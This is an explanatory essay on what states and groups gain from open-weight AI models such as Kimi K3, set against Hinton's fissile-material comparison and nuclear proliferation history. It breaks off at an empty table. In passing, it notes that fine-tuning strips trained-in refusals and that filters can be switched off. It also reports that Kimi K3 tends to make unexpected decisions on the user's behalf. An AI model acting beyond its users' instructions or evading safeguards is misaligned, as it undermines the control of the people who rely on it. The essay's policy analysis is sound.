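# Fine-Tuning Open-Weight AI Models: What States and Groups Gain Without Being Able to Build Their Own

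## What is handed over when a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to input. Few companies or states have the money, specialized chips and capable organization needed to train a leading model. Once the developer publishes the weights, people who could never have made the model can get a working copy, whether they work in a ministry, a hospital or a start-up, or belong to a criminal gang or an armed group. Publishing the weights can be compared to handing over a finished nuclear weapon design along with its fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that any bomb requires. How well the comparison fits depends on what the files contain and how much work remains after the download.

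### Pretraining, fine-tuning and serving

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the constants in that calculation. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes them as values the model has learned to meet an objective its developers set. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the long first stage. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, has the model predict what comes next, and shifts the weights slightly toward the right answer each time. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes pretraining a model of one trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model's developers then generated practice tasks for it to carry out with software tools, and later used reinforcement learning, in which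 the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected data or tasks, at a small fraction of the original cost. NTIA gives the example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training data left out. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common form of fine-tuning, the user trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to NTIA, customizing a model typically takes far less technical knowledge and computing power than training a new one, and the gap will probably widen.

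Serving means running a model on hardware so that people or programs can use it. This does not change the weights, but the hardware must repeat the model's calculation for every token of an answer. The weights therefore have to stay in fast memory throughout, and a big model occupies many chips at once.

### Kimi K3 and the other main open models

Two models from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI show the scale of the problem in late 2026. The first is Kimi K3. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* announcement of 16 July 2026 gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, another word for weights) and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot conceded there that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so some capability lag (the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one) remained. The largest Chinese models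 before K3 were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, at 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, a Reuters story carried by Prothom Alo.

K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning the same model trained further. Moonshot used substantially more computing power at this later stage than it had for K3, ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work, and reworked its training software to make that possible. "Further training" can therefore mean anything from one engineer's LoRA run to a leading laboratory's main project at the time, so the low price of a LoRA run doesn't show what the larger project would cost.

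| Model | Maker | Weights public | Parameters in total | Parameters active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | early November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The figures for R1 come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and those for K3.1 Pro from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The last column reflects a design that all four models use, called mixture of experts, which divides most of the weights into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. K3 has 896 blocks and uses 16 per token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but much less memory, since any block may be needed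 next and the operator has to keep them all available.

Alibaba's Qwen, Z.AI's GLM and Meta's Llama models are also open-weight. OpenAI, which otherwise keeps its models closed, has released open-weight models too, its first since 2019.

### A downloaded model and a hosted one

Most people use AI through a company's service. They open an account and type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (a channel through which one program calls another), and the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can watch for abuse, limit how much a customer uses, close the account, and change the model. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but once they are out they "cannot be recalled", according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

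A person who runs downloaded weights on their own machines needs no account, and no outsider sees the prompts. Taking the files off a website does little once copies exist. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. A second copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* files, in 96 numbered parts of about 17 gigabytes each, is already available under another user's account on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A downloaded copy also stays the same. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of simulated opinion surveys, counts this as a scientific advantage, because researchers can rerun open weights indefinitely, while a hosted model may change. However, a developer's later fixes reach only those who choose to install them.

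In a third arrangement, between these two, other companies host the published weights and sell access to the model. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Customers of such a host have accounts, and the host, rather than the developer, could monitor them. NTIA notes that large models are also more likely to run in commercial data centers, where a takedown request can have an effect. "No account, no monitoring, no recall" is therefore fully true only of users who run the model themselves, which for the largest models requires powerful hardware.

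The distinction also determines which safeguards survive. Developers can train safeguards against harmful use into the model or place them around it, for instance as a filter that screens requests. Safeguards placed around the model stay with the host. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that anyone with the weights can switch such filters off, while trained-in refusals come with the file but fine-tuning undoes them. They wrote for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which publishes open models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness. They rate data filtering more highly. It leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, although a user can still supply that material later. Moonshot took a step in that direction with K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before it released the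 weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. However, K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, was already public by then.

Users also get past the refusals of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its safeguards. However, the company running a closed model can notice these attempts and respond.

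### What comes with the weights, and what does not

Willison puts the download size of K3's weights at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single large consumer hard drive. The weights come with basic code for running the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page gives a few lines for loading the model and a single command for starting a server, but the command requires a suitable cluster of machines to be already in place.

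The third standard item is a licence. According to Willison, K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. Such terms influence established companies but do not deter a group that is breaking the law anyway, and NTIA observes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce in general. Because of the restrictions, Moonshot's own documents call K3 "open weight" and avoid "open source", which has a stricter meaning.

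Moonshot released more than is customary alongside the Kimi K3 weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists a detailed technical report and three pieces of the company's training infrastructure. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes the three pieces as fast low-level routines for the chips, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale.

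Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data and the full training code, and Tse and colleagues use that absence to distinguish "open-weight" models from fully open ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that replicating a model requires nearly all of its components and an account of how its developers worked. With the weights alone, a recipient can use and change the model but does not learn how to make the next one.

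Publishing the weights also doesn't hand over the developer's experience. K3 gets about two and a half times as much as Kimi K2 from a given amount of computing, which Moonshot attributes to a new design together with "refined training and data recipes". A technical report can describe the design, but the recipes are harder to pass on because they include everything the team tried and dropped. *Kimi K2* describes a technique the team invented to prevent loss spikes, the sudden jumps in error that can occur when a large training run becomes unstable, and the team completed pretraining without one. Any reader can copy that technique, but recognizing the next problem of that kind in the middle of an expensive run takes people who have been through one before.

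### Three terms for what the recipient has or lacks

Development capacity is the staff, chips, money and management needed to train a leading model from scratch. Someone can buy a car without being able to design its engine or build the plant that produces it. Similarly, CSET describes open weights as a way to obtain a model without the resources to develop one.

Adoption capacity is the money, skills and organizational change needed to use an existing technology effectively. A clinic that buys an electronic records system gains little from it until the nurses learn to use it, someone transfers the old files, and the staff agree on who enters what. Publishing a model's weights does not supply adoption capacity. CSET warns that many recipients may lack the data to fine-tune a model well, or the computing power to use it at scale.

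Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not convey. A first-time baker with a good recipe and the right flour will still misjudge dough that an experienced baker can judge by touch. When a model's weights are released, the term applies both to the skill of the engineers who trained it and to the skill involved in whatever work the recipient hopes to do with its help.

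### Five steps from the file to an effect

A published model changes nothing in the world until somebody puts it to work. The way there has five steps.

1. Obtain the file. This takes ordinary computer skills, a fast connection and disk space.
2. Secure hardware. Buying or renting the chips and keeping a large model running on them (Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked accelerators for K3) takes money, purchasing channels and systems engineers.
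3. Adapt the model. Fine-tuning it for a language, a subject or a purpose takes machine-learning skill, and judgment about which data to use and whether the result is any better.
4. Connect it to tools and data. Linking the model to search, databases or other programs, so that it can act as well as answer, takes software engineering and patient testing.
5. Use it in an operation. This takes knowledge of the field in question, whether tax collection, drug research or fraud, and the ability to direct people.

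The fourth step is harder than it looks, and two of the weaknesses Moonshot lists in K3's launch announcement concern it. If the surrounding software fails to return the model's complete earlier reasoning at each turn, its output quality "may become highly unstable". K3 also tends to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, so Moonshot advises setting explicit limits. The company has little to gain from inventing such faults. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card recommends a ready-made agent program, Kimi Code, that avoids the first one.

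A single party also does not have to take all five steps. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four tiers. Ordinary users run the models they find, skilled developers can use LoRA on a single machine, professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, and the top tier has resources comparable to the developer's own. Once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can skip the third step and download the altered version. Hosting companies can likewise take over the second step for models they are willing to carry.

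Tse and colleagues nonetheless expect misuse of the very largest models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. That expectation rests mostly on the second step, since a single shared copy can remove the burden of the third. Neither a host nor a shared copy supplies the fifth step, and uplift becomes visible only at that step. Uplift is how much better a person or group does at a task with the model than with the other resources they could have used.

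## The argument that weights are like fissile material

The best-known comparison of published weights with nuclear material comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation*, an interview with Curt Jaimungal released on the Theories of Everything podcast on 18 January 2025, Hinton argues that small states don't have nuclear bombs mainly because fissile material is so hard to get. He says a trained foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks) plays the same role in AI, since hardly anyone can afford to train one. In his view, a company that publishes the weights therefore removes the main constraint on bad actors.

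Hinton had used a more drastic image a year before, at a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he compared open-sourcing big models to being able to "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops, and urged regulators to stop the practice. In the Nobel Foundation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from December 2024, he called releasing large models' weights "crazy" and named cyberattacks and the design of viruses like Covid as the dangers.

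The 2025 version, which compares weights to fissile material, makes a more modest claim than the comparison to a finished bomb bought in a shop, because someone who obtains the material still has to build the weapon. It is therefore easier to defend. Fissile material supplied with a finished weapon design would fall between the two.

### Four premises and the evidence for each

Hinton did not set the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

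1. Making the base model is what keeps most actors out.
2. Publication removes that obstacle.
3. What remains is easy.
4. The result is comparable to a weapon.

Premise 1 is plainly true if "out" means unable to make a leading model. R&D World, reporting Hinton's views, puts the cost of training a large language model at more than $100 million, which most criminal groups could not afford. It is less clear that these groups were ever unable to use one, since hosted models were available to them too. They lacked a copy outside any company's control. We could learn how much that matters by comparing what the same kinds of groups have done with hosted and with downloaded models, but not by looking at training budgets.

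Premise 2 depends partly on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a recipient of the weights avoids most of the expense. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 is still expensive, however. Premise 2 also depends on whether the model has the dangerous ability. The developer may have filtered the relevant material out of the training data, or the ability may so far exist only in closed models. Testers can settle this by examining the published model.

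The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the premise Hinton supports least. In the Nobel interview, he says only that people take a large model and "then fine tune it". Three kinds of evidence bear on whether that is enough. Fine-tuning experiments measure what it costs to change a model and what the change adds. Trials with novices show whether untrained people get further with a model than without one. The record of states, companies and violent groups shows what they have managed outside a laboratory. Nuclear history tests the other half of the comparison. If states with access to fissile material still needed many years to build a bomb, or gave up, then the material was never the only serious barrier.

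Premise 4 is about the size of the harm. The relevant evidence is how much a model adds to people's ability to carry out dangerous tasks, and how much damage real incidents have caused. The harm may well differ by field. A model that could take a novice all the way to a working pathogen would justify the comparison to a nuclear weapon, but one that writes better phishing emails would not, even if it satisfied the other three premises.

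Hinton's appeal to regulators also assumes that a restriction would keep capable models away from the people he fears. The argument's four premises do not include this assumption, so someone could accept all four and still reject a ban because they think it would not work.

### What corresponds to the uranium

Several writers use the same nuclear vocabulary as Hinton but assign the parts differently, and so reach different conclusions about what governments should guard.

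Arguello's view in *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* is closest to his. She calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI and describes their release as a direct transfer of operational power, with no kill switch afterwards. She draws on nuclear policy to argue for protecting the core source of danger rather than giving it away.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI chips, rather than weights, to enriched uranium. They want governments to license chip sales, record where each chip is and inspect data centers. They class weights as sensitive information, alongside the design details of nuclear weapons and the protocols for making bioweapons. They write that a published bioweapon "cookbook" is "irreversibly proliferated", and suggest that publicly releasing weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat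 than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists would get them too. They propose an international ban on publishing models above certain capability thresholds, such as the level of an expert virologist. Most open-weight models would remain legal.

Sastry and colleagues compare training to enrichment. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor, and both yield a product whose quality determines its uses. They liken a single chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. A trained model would then correspond to enriched uranium, which is nearly Hinton's position. But they say there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". Weapon design information is easy to copy but has often proved insufficient for building a bomb, while enriched uranium is much closer to sufficient but cannot be copied. Published weights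 are as easy to copy as a design, yet they let a person with moderate machine-learning expertise skip the expensive training.

| Source | Counterpart of fissile material | Place of the weights | What to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | The trained model | The scarce material itself | Publication of large models |
| Arguello | The weights | The "fissile core" | The weights |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Advanced AI chips | Sensitive information, like a weapon design | Chips, and publication above a capability threshold |
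| Sastry and colleagues | Chips, with training as enrichment | The product of enrichment, but without a nuclear parallel once published | Computing power, and weights before they spread |

These mappings differ on what a recipient still lacks after downloading the weights. If the weights are the uranium, the recipient already has the scarce ingredient, but if the chips are, the recipient has a very good design and still needs the material. Which mapping is more accurate depends on the model's size. A small model runs on an ordinary computer, so the chips hardly matter. The largest models need equipment that a ministry can buy but an armed group would struggle to obtain, let alone keep running. The account by Sastry and colleagues covers both cases best because it separates the cost of making a model from the ease of passing it on.

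### Where the comparison fails

Weights differ from uranium because anyone who has them can copy them without limit. A state that gives away ten kilograms of uranium has ten kilograms less, and the recipient can't turn them into twenty. Just Security observes that, despite American export controls, Chinese open-weight models are spreading in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains. Unlimited copying strengthens Hinton's warning, since inspectors can sometimes recover stolen uranium but nobody can recover a widely copied file. But every running copy needs its own hardware, so a gang with one server gets only one server's worth of work out of a download, no matter how many copies it makes.

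Weights also become outdated. A leading model from two years ago is now a poor one, whereas highly enriched uranium from the 1960s is in practice as usable as ever. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so nonproliferation can delay access by no more than that.

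A model becomes less dangerous with age only where attackers and defenders are competing to outpace each other. An old hacking model becomes less useful as software owners fix the flaws it can find. A model that can help someone produce a pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years, and the pathogen will be no less infectious. Old capabilities also become cheaper to use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. So a published model may lose its commercial value while more and more people can afford to run an equally capable one.

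Hinton himself grants a third difference. In another podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said the biggest difference between the two technologies is that AI is "mostly very good", with uses in healthcare, education and nearly every industry, while nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up. He concluded that nobody will stop the development of AI, and that a treaty modeled on nuclear disarmament would fail, partly because no country would let others look into its servers. AI's usefulness also counts against a ban on publishing weights, because if most users of an open model are doing something useful, a ban takes something away from all of them in order to hinder a few.

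The usual reply is that good uses increase the drawbacks of a restriction without reducing the harm it would prevent. Nuclear materials also have peaceful uses, and nuclear policy allows power stations to use low-enriched uranium while restricting weapons-grade uranium. The virologist threshold of Hendrycks and colleagues copies that approach. It will be harder to apply because inspectors can measure enrichment as a single number, whereas a model has many abilities, and the same knowledge can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. The closest equivalent to low-enriched uranium is a model trained on filtered data, but users can partly undo the effects of the filtering.

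Finally, weights are useful for defence. Enriched uranium protects its owner only by threatening retaliation, which does little to deter a terrorist group with no territory to lose. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it. Hinton himself relies on this kind of defence, saying in the One Decision interview that the only hope was for those with the most resources to build powerful benevolent AI that keeps the malicious AI of bad actors under control.

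It is unclear how much this helps the case for publication. Hinton's version requires the defenders to have better models than the attackers. Many defenders could also do their work with a hosted model. Published weights still help those who can't send their data to an outside company, such as a hospital or a defence ministry, and those who can't count on a foreign supplier to keep serving them. Repair is also much faster in some fields than in others. A software company can send out a fix in days, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach millions of people.

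Because weights can be copied, publishing them is worse than the nuclear comparison suggests, but their peaceful and defensive uses make it better. The effect of ageing depends on the kind of harm. None of these differences affects premise 3, because a technology can be copyable, short-lived and mostly benign and still be either easy or hard to turn into a weapon.

### The case for publishing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, rejects the nuclear comparison. He has argued that nuclear weapons exist to destroy cities, while AI exists to make people more capable. This is a weak reply to Hinton, since a tool's purpose does not limit what a thief does with it. LeCun's other argument is stronger. He expects people to get most of their information through AI systems, and thinks it dangerous for a few companies to control all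 of them. The fissile-material argument does not account for that danger. Anyone who accepts Hinton's premises still has to weigh the risk of wide access against the risk of a few firms, or the governments with power over them, deciding what everyone else may use.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which treats AI as a powerful but ordinary general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world only as fast as organizations learn to use it, as those technologies did. This bears directly on premise 3, because it implies that a group with a capable model still has a good deal of work to do before it can achieve anything with it. They also argue that a model often can't distinguish good uses from bad. The text of a phishing email may be harmless, and what makes it an attack is the recipient and the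 link. They conclude that defences belong further along, in the mail filter and the browser. They regard nonproliferation as hard to enforce and also harmful in itself, because if the world depends on a few closely guarded models, a failure in one of them could do widespread damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree with part of this, writing that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and is valuable because it gives society time to become more resilient. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much time it gives. Narayanan and Kapoor's few months would hardly be enough to secure a water utility's computers. But their estimate is for a world where companies publish some strong models whenever they like and sell access to others. If the main developers agreed to hold back a particular dangerous ability, the gap for that ability might be considerably longer. The weakest part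 of the proposal seems to be that such an agreement would have to include the Chinese companies that now publish the largest models.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, disputes the assumption that restriction works. He argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal channels, foreign cloud companies, and suppliers outside Western regulation. The authorities then see less of what is happening, and the risk may be no smaller. He adds that a ban on publication would not stop people from tampering with hosted models through fine-tuning.

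His evidence for displacement is suggestive but indirect. He cites an American prosecution over the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The smuggling case is about hardware, and the survey is about office workers using public chatbots against company rules. Both show that people evade restrictions they find burdensome, but not how many dangerous users would get hold of a capable model that no developer had published, which is the case Hinton has in mind.

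Gomes's argument about poorer countries is harder to dismiss. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI runs on. Most states cannot train a leading model and will not be able to soon, so their options are to adapt someone else's weights or rent a service from an American or Chinese company. For them, the obstacle in premise 1 keeps a health ministry from having a model in its own language. Gomes concedes that the freedom to alter weights produces both the benefit to these states and the security risk, so the two cannot be separated. He would therefore keep publication legal and move the controls into the chips, which could record large training runs and confirm that they comply with agreed rules. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar controls on chips, but they would also forbid the most dangerous releases.

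### Official and company positions, 2024 to 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked NTIA to study models with widely available weights, and the agency reported in July 2024. It judged publication by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it regularly and keep the ability to act.

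The marginal-risk test, which is the same idea as uplift, is still a good one, but NTIA's finding is out of date. Meta had published Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, a week before the finding appeared. Kimi K3 has nearly seven times as many parameters and benefits from two more years of improvements in training methods. NTIA explicitly limited its conclusion to the evidence available at the time, so that conclusion does not show whether publishing K3 was safe.

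By 2026 the argument in Washington had moved to China and trade. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, but a year later Kimi K3 provoked a strong official reaction. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) criticizes that reaction. According to the article, Washington turned to its strongest trade and sanctions tools, but its complaint was about fraudulent access to American companies' APIs and the use of smuggled chips, not open weights as such. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" also concerns intellectual property.

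The article responds to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball attributes China's open-weight releases partly to its usual strategy of aggressive exports and, by the article's account, fears that they will destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. The article replies that free substitutes are no threat as long as customers will pay for something better, and that if they won't, they have judged the premium not worth it. Both sides are arguing about who can afford to train the next model. Hinton is concerned about what a malicious recipient does with the present one, and that concern would be the same if the model were American and its maker had paid for every chip.

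Microsoft (2026) argued for American open-weight models in an August letter, on grounds of competition, innovation and control. It compared them to open-source software, which American companies, the armed forces and federal agencies came to build on, and said American leadership will depend more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model. Microsoft sells the computing power that such models run on, so it stands to gain if they become common.

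The EU's AI Act, as Gomes describes it, treats a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as a possible systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer, but publishing the model remains legal. Someone who later modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

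There are many options between a ban and unrestricted release, and some publishers have begun to use them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* does not treat "open" and "closed" as the only choices. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from K3.1 Pro and the framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI are two examples of a middle course. Both companies still publish very large models, but they have in effect accepted that some knowledge should be kept out of the weights.

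## What nuclear history shows about the steps after design and material

Hinton's comparison depends on the rest being easy for whoever gets the scarce ingredient. We can check this for nuclear weapons, because several states and at least two violent groups have tried to get them and got stuck at different points. The most useful cases are those where someone already had a design, fissile material, or both.

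Making the nuclear material takes most of the effort of building a bomb. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, cite a US Defense Department estimate that it accounts for 90 percent of the overall difficulty. Matthew Bunn later told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that making the material also took more than 90 percent of the work and money in the American wartime programme, the Manhattan Project. But that project cost about $2 billion at the time, so the remaining tenth could still have come to nearly $200 million. It was also the first attempt. A later group knows that a bomb is possible and can read much of what the first builders had to discover, so we need estimates that take this into account.

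### How small a team could do it

In 1977, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, considered two kinds of bomb builder. The first was a small group outside any government that already had the material. It would need at least one person able to find and understand the technical literature in several fields, and one all-round technician. According to the passage Bunn and Wier quote, the equipment need not cost more than a fraction of a million dollars. But the Office added that such a group probably couldn't predict how powerful its bomb would be, that the bomb might not work, and that a careless member could die making it.

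The second builder was a state that wanted reliable weapons. The Office thought this would take more than a dozen very competent people with experience in several fields, about two years, and a few tens of millions of dollars. That sum excluded the material and the scientific and technical institutions that the Office assumed the state already had. The Office's estimate for a terrorist group was a team of two, mainly because a group may settle for a crude weapon while a state needs a dependable one. The Office also judged that a national effort would depend more on the particular people involved than on the country's technological base.

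In "Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?" (1987), Carson Mark, Theodore Taylor and three other former American weapons designers put the minimum at three or four specialists, and probably more, according to Moore's *Nuclear Terrorism*. No one person would have all the necessary skills, which ranged from metallurgy and nuclear physics to explosives, electronics and radiation hazards. Their main conclusions are excerpted in a University of Vermont collection for student debaters, *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*. Despite that title, the designers ruled out only sophisticated weapons for an improvised group. They concluded that a group new to the work could build a crude bomb if it met a number of requirements, but that it would need skills that people who raid a plant or hijack a shipment don't usually have. To be ready soon after getting the material, it would have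 to prepare carefully well in advance. Bunn and Wier call the paper perhaps the most authoritative public treatment of the subject, partly because experts with different views had to agree on what it said.

Bunn and Wier conclude that a well-organized, sophisticated group with enough material might well succeed in building a bomb, and that the team could be as small as a single al-Qaeda cell. They think sceptics confuse the difficulty of producing the material with the difficulty of building the bomb, and wrongly judge terrorists by the standards of an army, which needs weapons that are safe, reliable and light enough for a missile.

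James Moore, an analyst at Canada's defence department, is one of the sceptics, although he also regards the material as the main obstacle. He reviewed two books from 2005 that estimated the job would take about a dozen specialists a year. He objects that such estimates assume competent people and then conclude that competent people could do it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited more than 300 scientists, but a RAND report that Moore quotes describes many of them as second-rate. Al-Qaeda's main buyer of nuclear material in the 1990s apparently had no scientific training and fell for several swindles. Bunn and Wier accept that neither group seems to have put together the capabilities needed for a bomb.

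Neither side expects the job to need a large workforce, but they disagree about whether a violent group can find a handful of people who are good enough, keep them, and get them to work together for a year or more. Money seems to matter less. In Waterman (2006), *No Real Terror A Bomb Threat*, the American nuclear scientists Zimmerman and Lewis put the cost of a crude bomb at under $10 million for a team that already had access to the material. That is well above the 1977 figure, which covered only equipment, but a rich sect or a wealthy backer could afford it.

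All these figures are judgments, since no group is known to have obtained enough material to try. They may also not be very independent of views about what terrorists want. *Would they?* (2008), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, included a half-joking chart that plotted authors' views on whether terrorists want to use nuclear weapons against their views on whether terrorists could build them. The two were fairly closely correlated, although there is no obvious reason why a group's desire to use a weapon should be much of a guide to its ability to build one.

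In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the American government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who were chosen for their ignorance of the subject, according to *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* in Nautilus. Using only unclassified information, they produced a design that Bunn and Wier describe as workable. Much later, the weapons laboratories built a simple device to show a Senate committee that terrorists could build one. The experiment is good evidence that a few capable newcomers can work out a design, but the physicists never had to build it. Laboratories with decades of experience built the later device, so neither test had inexperienced people do the whole job, which Moore doubts they could do.

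### Libya, Iraq and South Africa

Libya had money and bought both documents and equipment from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who traded nuclear technology abroad. The weapon documents that Libya gave to American officials in 2003 contained detailed instructions, but experts who examined them found a few key parts missing, according to Moore. Khan apparently also promised a complete production system. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, doubts that anybody in Libya could have used it. He points out that Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, had already bought sophisticated Western arms that nobody in his armed forces could operate.

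The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared the Libyan and Iraqi programmes using archives and interviews. *Unclear Physics*, the Wilson Center's notice of her seminar, says Libya "did not come close" to a bomb. She blames much of this on the weakness of the Libyan state. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* explains that Gaddafi had dismantled Libya's institutions to keep power in his own hands, which left him with little means of running a long technical project. The Libyan case is good evidence that a rich buyer can't buy a working programme piece by piece. But Libya never had the fissile material, so we can't tell how it would have fared at the last step. We also can't separate the effect of weak institutions from that of weak commitment. A summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, says both programmes failed mainly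 because neither leader made the bomb his top priority.

Iraq had enough material for a first weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to make one bomb from highly enriched uranium that it already held as fuel for research reactors. The plan allowed months for this. Allied bombing interrupted the work in January 1991, and Iraq never finished.

The people assigned to this effort were experienced. Moore notes that Iraqi weapons scientists had needed several years to reach a workable design, and Bunn and Wier say that Iraq spent billions of dollars trying to produce its own material. The New York Review of Books, in its review of Braut-Hegghammer's book, says that both Libya and Iraq had money, but Iraq also had scientists. Saddam Hussein had also weakened his state, but he did so by splitting it into rival parts rather than dismantling it. The Wilson Center notice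 says that Iraq "almost managed" to get a bomb.

The Iraqi case suggests that ready-made material can turn an open-ended programme into a plan with a deadline. It doesn't show whether the deadline was realistic, because the war began before it. It is also weak evidence of what a newcomer could have done with the same uranium, since a newcomer would have lacked Iraq's scientists and years of preparation.

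South Africa enriched its own uranium, built six simple weapons by the end of the 1980s, and then dismantled them. Bunn and Wier describe the assembly site as a very ordinary-looking warehouse with about 4,000 square meters of floor space, on land belonging to the state arms company. The builders deliberately left off anything that would attract attention, such as satellite equipment on the roof. A building of that size has room for a workshop and its staff, but not for the thousands of people who worked at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs.

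South Africa is therefore the best evidence that the last stage can be small, at least for a builder content with a few simple weapons. But the South African organization had already done the larger task of producing the uranium, and its weapons staff could draw on an arms company, a nuclear industry and the colleagues who had done that work. Someone who was given the uranium would have had less to do but would have learned much less before starting on the weapon.

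Pakistan may be the closest historical case of a state being given both a design and material. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave it blueprints in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis concludes that the gift did little to speed up the Pakistani programme, because its staff still had to learn how to build a bomb. This would seriously weaken Hinton's comparison if the evidence were better, but the reports relied on accounts by Khan, who is not a neutral witness. Pakistan also wanted an industry that could go on producing weapons, so its slow progress toward one doesn't show how soon it could have made two crude bombs from the Chinese uranium.

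| Case | Design | Material | People and institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
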